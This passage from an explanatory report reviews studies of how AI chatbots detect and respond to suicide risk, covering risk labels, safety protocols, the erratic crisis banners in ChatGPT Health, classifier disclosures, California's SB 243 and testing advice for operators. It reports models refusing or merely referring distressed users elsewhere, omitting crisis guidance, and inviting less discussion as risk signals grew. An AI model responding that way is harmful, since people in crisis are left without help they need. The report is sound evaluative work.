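| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The label reduced Llama's refusals on these posts from 12.9% to 1.2%, counting replies that only referred the person elsewhere as refusals. But it also raised the share of flawed replies from Llama, Gemma, Phi and GPT-4o mini. Across all three datasets, the label significantly raised response risk in seven of 24 comparisons, significantly lowered it in five and made no significant difference in 12.

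In Gemma's replies to the posts from X, for example, the share of inattentive replies fell from 11.9% to 6.2% with the label, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included irrelevant or unreliable support services and unwarranted advice to seek urgent help. In a separate experiment, the researchers suppressed the internal signal behind refusals in two models. Refusals fell in all six comparisons, but flawed replies became more common in five.

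The protocol significantly reduced response risk in 22 of 24 comparisons, mostly to 5% or less. A correct label is therefore of little use unless the model can act on it appropriately. The same probably applies to a role or scene sentence that improves labeling by a point or two.

The label helped in some cases when the model also had the protocol. For Gemini's replies to the posts from X, response risk was 16.9% with the post alone, 16.5% with the protocol added, and 2.1% with both the protocol and the label. Gemini may have placed many of these posts at the lowest level of concern, whereas the label placed all of them at the middle level. Phi's refusal rate on the Reddit posts fell from 10.7% with the protocol to 0.7% with the protocol and the label.

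Tying the instructions to the label also makes a wrong label more dangerous. Under the protocol, a model given the lowest level should not mention suicide or crisis resources unless the post calls for it. If a classifier missed someone at risk, the model might also skip the question about safety. Goel and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong labels.

The role sentence also differed between conditions. The model was told it was a "helpful and empathetic assistant" when it received the post alone, and a "supportive, safety-focused assistant" when it also received the protocol. Role sentences usually have small effects, so this difference is unlikely to explain a drop from about 50% to 3%. The risk measure is a bigger concern. The protocol supplies correct hotline numbers and, at the crisis level, forbids general advice and limits the reply to about 150 words. A short reply with a fixed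 structure has fewer chances to contain one of the 29 flaws, but it may not help the person more.

### Context from users and earlier conversations

An operator writes a role and a scene once, but a deployed model also receives messages from its users. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, 2026) built 2,075 mental health questions from four elements: the user's background, the topic, the context (the situation the user describes) and the tone. GPT-4o turned each combination into a message, and Llama 3.3 answered it.

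Human annotators found hallucinations, meaning false or invented clinical content, in 6.5% of the answers and omissions of necessary guidance in 13.2%. The omission rate was 36.2% on questions about crisis and suicidality and about 11% on all other topics. Omissions are hard for users to notice because an answer can be warm and fluent but leave out the crisis line.

To find out which elements mattered, the researchers matched failed answers with successful ones whose questions were similar on three elements, and compared the fourth. Only context differed significantly. For omissions, the questions with failed answers had longer contexts (21.6 words versus 12.9), which were harder to read and had more ambiguous pronouns.

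Ni and colleagues conclude that both context and tone affect the risk of failure. But the evidence for tone comes from a statistical model that predicts failures, and the matched comparisons did not confirm it. The evidence that user background has no effect is also weak, since a typical detail such as an age group appeared in only about 2% of the questions, or about 40, among which one would expect five or six omissions. The lack of a topic effect is hard to reconcile with the 36.2% omission rate on crisis questions, and may mean that many of those cases had no close match.

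Even the longer contexts were short compared with what people in distress write. Posts average 151 words in the Reddit collection that Goel and colleagues drew on. If longer text causes omissions, tests with brief questions will underestimate how often they occur.

Ordinary medical details can also affect a safeguard. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Each scenario had 16 variants, which differed in details such as the patient's race and sex. The study ran each variant with and without laboratory results and vital signs.

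A banner offering crisis help appeared in 41 of the 224 responses. In one scenario, where the patient had a specific method in mind, it appeared in all 16 variants without the medical data and in none of those with it. In another scenario, it appeared in all 16 variants with the data and in seven without. Four scenarios never triggered the banner, including two in which the patient had a method in mind.

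According to the abstract, the banner appeared more often when patients described no specific method. It appeared in 25 of 128 responses (20%) when the patient described no method and in 16 of 96 (17%) when the patient described one. Because the variants of a scenario mostly gave the same result, the comparison effectively has only seven data points. The test is good evidence that the banner was erratic, but not that it appeared more often in less dangerous cases.

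Earlier messages are also part of the context. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor in each message. As the conversation went on, the model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further discussion, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend. Because each message added a risk factor, the experiment can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of greater apparent danger.

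A deployed model may read text that neither the user nor the operator wrote. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. ChatGPT reads them when they seem relevant to a serious concern. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 39%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could affect later replies.

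### What developers publish about their classifiers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is over 1.2 million people a week.

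This estimate depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's detection system. If the system wrongly counted one user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people, a third of the estimate. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, but its post does not give the rate of false positives or missed cases.

OpenAI says it develops its safeguards by writing detailed guides to sensitive conversations, having outside experts review them and testing its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. Clinicians who rated the models' responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even the standard for a good response is uncertain. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that some content got past the safeguards, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the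 company was adjusting the thresholds.

Anthropic uses a separate classifier on Claude.ai, which *Protecting well-being of users* describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained person. Anthropic's published protocol also includes users seeking help for someone else. A flag therefore means that crisis resources might be useful, which can be true even when the user is not at risk, so a banner shown to a novelist would be correct by Anthropic's definition but a false alarm by a clinical one.

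Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. These figures describe the model's replies, and neither document gives the classifier's rate of misses or false alarms. Anthropic also ran the tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai. This is a sensible way to study the model's underlying tendencies, but it doesn't show how the model behaves with those instructions.

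### California's SB 243

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators of some chatbots to measure suicidal thoughts. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or internal research, among others. It probably doesn't cover a hospital's risk score or a program that scans a forum.

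Operators must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report the number of referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law also requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not define them. An operator might cite a good benchmark score, but that score may not apply to its own service. For example, the moderation endpoint that Krishnan and colleagues tested did far worse on short statements, which look more like chat messages, than on long Reddit posts.

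The annual reports won't show whether a method works either. The number of referrals can rise because more users are in distress or because the operator lowered its alarm threshold. It also doesn't show how many people the system missed or wrongly flagged. An independent audit could have examined these errors, but late amendments removed the requirement for one, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

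### Checks for operators

Panda and colleagues recommend treating prompt design as a controlled part of the method. An operator following this advice would save the full prompt with the model version and temperature, and treat any change as a new classifier. Even one added rule can change many labels, as Lin's depression ratings showed. Before switching prompts, the operator should run both versions on the same messages, count the labels that change, and compare the errors with a paired test.

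The same comparison is necessary when the model changes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart. The score improved from 0.273 to 0.926 on difficult mental health conversations and from 0.874 to 0.933 on messages expressing an intent to self-harm. Both versions had the same name, but an alarm threshold chosen for the August version might have been wrong for the October one. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* similarly notes that the ChatGPT Health test assessed the service at a single point in time. Panda and colleagues call for tests on several models as a minimum standard for clinical studies.

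Test messages should resemble what users send, including long stories, unclear references and irrelevant facts. Ni and colleagues recommend varying the length, source and emotional tone of the context, and treating omissions as a primary safety outcome. Tests also need to cover the whole service. Testing only the chatbot's written reply would not have revealed the missing banners in ChatGPT Health, and testing a model without its system prompt leaves out the operator's framing.

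Operators should report misses and false alarms separately. *Large language models for late-life depression* does this for three chatbots, with 90 responses from each.

| Chatbot | Under-triage | Over-triage | No clear recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% | 5.6% |

The chatbots differed significantly in under-triage but not in over-triage, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

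Human review can prevent some harm from false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can alert a person the user chose in advance. After an automated system detects a serious concern, a small team of trained people reviews the situation, and ChatGPT sends the alert only if they agree that it may be serious.

Reviewers who see only flagged conversations can't find the ones the system missed. Suppose a service has 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million of them at risk, and its system misses a fifth of that group. The 240,000 missed people would make up about one in 3,300 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to check about 100,000 unflagged users at random to find 30. Reviewing mostly conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold would be more efficient.

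Operators can also test the system regularly with messages that clinicians have judged high-risk. If the system catches 300 out of 300, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of messages of that kind.
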